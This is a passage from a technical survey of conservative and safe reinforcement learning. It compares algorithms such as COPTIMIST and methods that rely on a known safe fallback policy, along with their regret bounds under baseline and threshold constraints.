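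The weights can become extreme. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions at random and the new one picks its preferred action 90% of the time. After ten steps, an episode made up entirely of preferred actions has a weight of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. The estimate then needs roughly 140 times as many episodes as a direct trial of the new policy. With 100 steps, it needs about 3 × 10²¹ times as many.

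Daoudi and colleagues' algorithm, COPTIMIST, caps the weights and compares each new policy with the mixture of all policies played so far. It adds up pessimistic estimates for all past policies and the candidate, and plays the candidate if the total meets the baseline constraint. The proof assumes that no policy in the permitted class differs too much from any mixture of others. Under the most favourable version of this assumption, and leaving out other factors, regret is of order √K plus the familiar term Δ₀/(αV₀·(αV₀ + Δ₀)).

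In a simulated task where a car has to climb a hill, COPTIMIST never violated the constraint. However, α was 0.5, so the car could lose up to half of the baseline's reward. Daoudi and colleagues also capped the uncertainty margins at 20 because the theoretical ones were too cautious, so the theorem does not cover this experiment.

For larger problems, they replaced importance sampling with neural networks that predict each policy's value. They trained five networks on different subsets of the data and used the disagreement between them to measure uncertainty. This method has no proven guarantee, but on two simulated walking robots, with α = 0.2 and three runs each, the learner was safe most of the time. The networks tended to overestimate values, so the learner had to aim for a stricter limit than the one it was required to meet.

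Some of these problems have no numerical rewards. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* identifies learning from comparisons between whole episodes as an open problem, because a safety test would have to account for the states that the learner's own policy leads to.

### What a known safe policy provides

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee for very large state spaces, assuming that transition probabilities are linear in d known features. The learner maximises reward while keeping the expected total of a second quantity, such as remaining battery charge, at or above b in every episode. The threshold b is fixed rather than set as a fraction of a baseline's performance. The learner knows one policy whose expected total exceeds b by a margin ξ.

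In each episode, the algorithm builds a policy by weighing an optimistic estimate of the reward against λ times a pessimistic estimate of the protected quantity, so a larger λ gives more weight to safety. It uses binary search to find a small λ whose policy passes the safety test. If even the largest λ fails, it plays the safe policy.

The safe policy gives the learner something to play before it can verify any other policy, and provides data about the states it visits. Once the uncertainty about those states is well below ξ, policies close to the safe one pass the test, and the learner can explore from them. Without a margin, they might never pass, because the uncertainty never reaches zero. Kitamura and colleagues prove that the safe policy is needed in at most about d³H⁴/ξ² episodes, up to a logarithmic factor. Regret is of order √(d⁵H⁸K)/ξ, plus a term of order 1/ξ².

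If V₀ is known and the same in every episode, a per-episode baseline constraint fits this form, with b = (1 − α)V₀ and ξ = αV₀. The general bound then multiplies the main regret term by 1/(αV₀), whereas StepMix's bound only adds a term. As with cost limits in bandits, the bounds differ because the best policy always exceeds the limit of a baseline constraint by at least αV₀, but may lie exactly on a general threshold.

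A small starting margin need not slow the learner permanently. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, study problems with finitely many states in which an adversary may set the losses. The learner starts with a policy whose margin is d (here not the number of features), while the best achievable margin is ρ. It first searches, without violating any limit, for a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2, then uses that policy as its new fallback. The search takes about 1/(dρ) episodes, and total regret is of order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), which matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring all other factors, for d = 0.01, ρ = 0.5 and a million episodes, regret is about 2,200, compared with 100,000 if the learner keeps its original fallback.

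For a baseline constraint, d is αV₀ and ρ is αV₀ + Δ₀, so the term 1/(dρ) becomes 1/(αV₀(αV₀ + Δ₀)). Yang and colleagues' bound on the number of fallback episodes contains the same factor.

*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) also deals with large state spaces, but its guarantee covers only the single policy deployed after training. This guarantee suits learning in a simulator, where failures during training do no harm.
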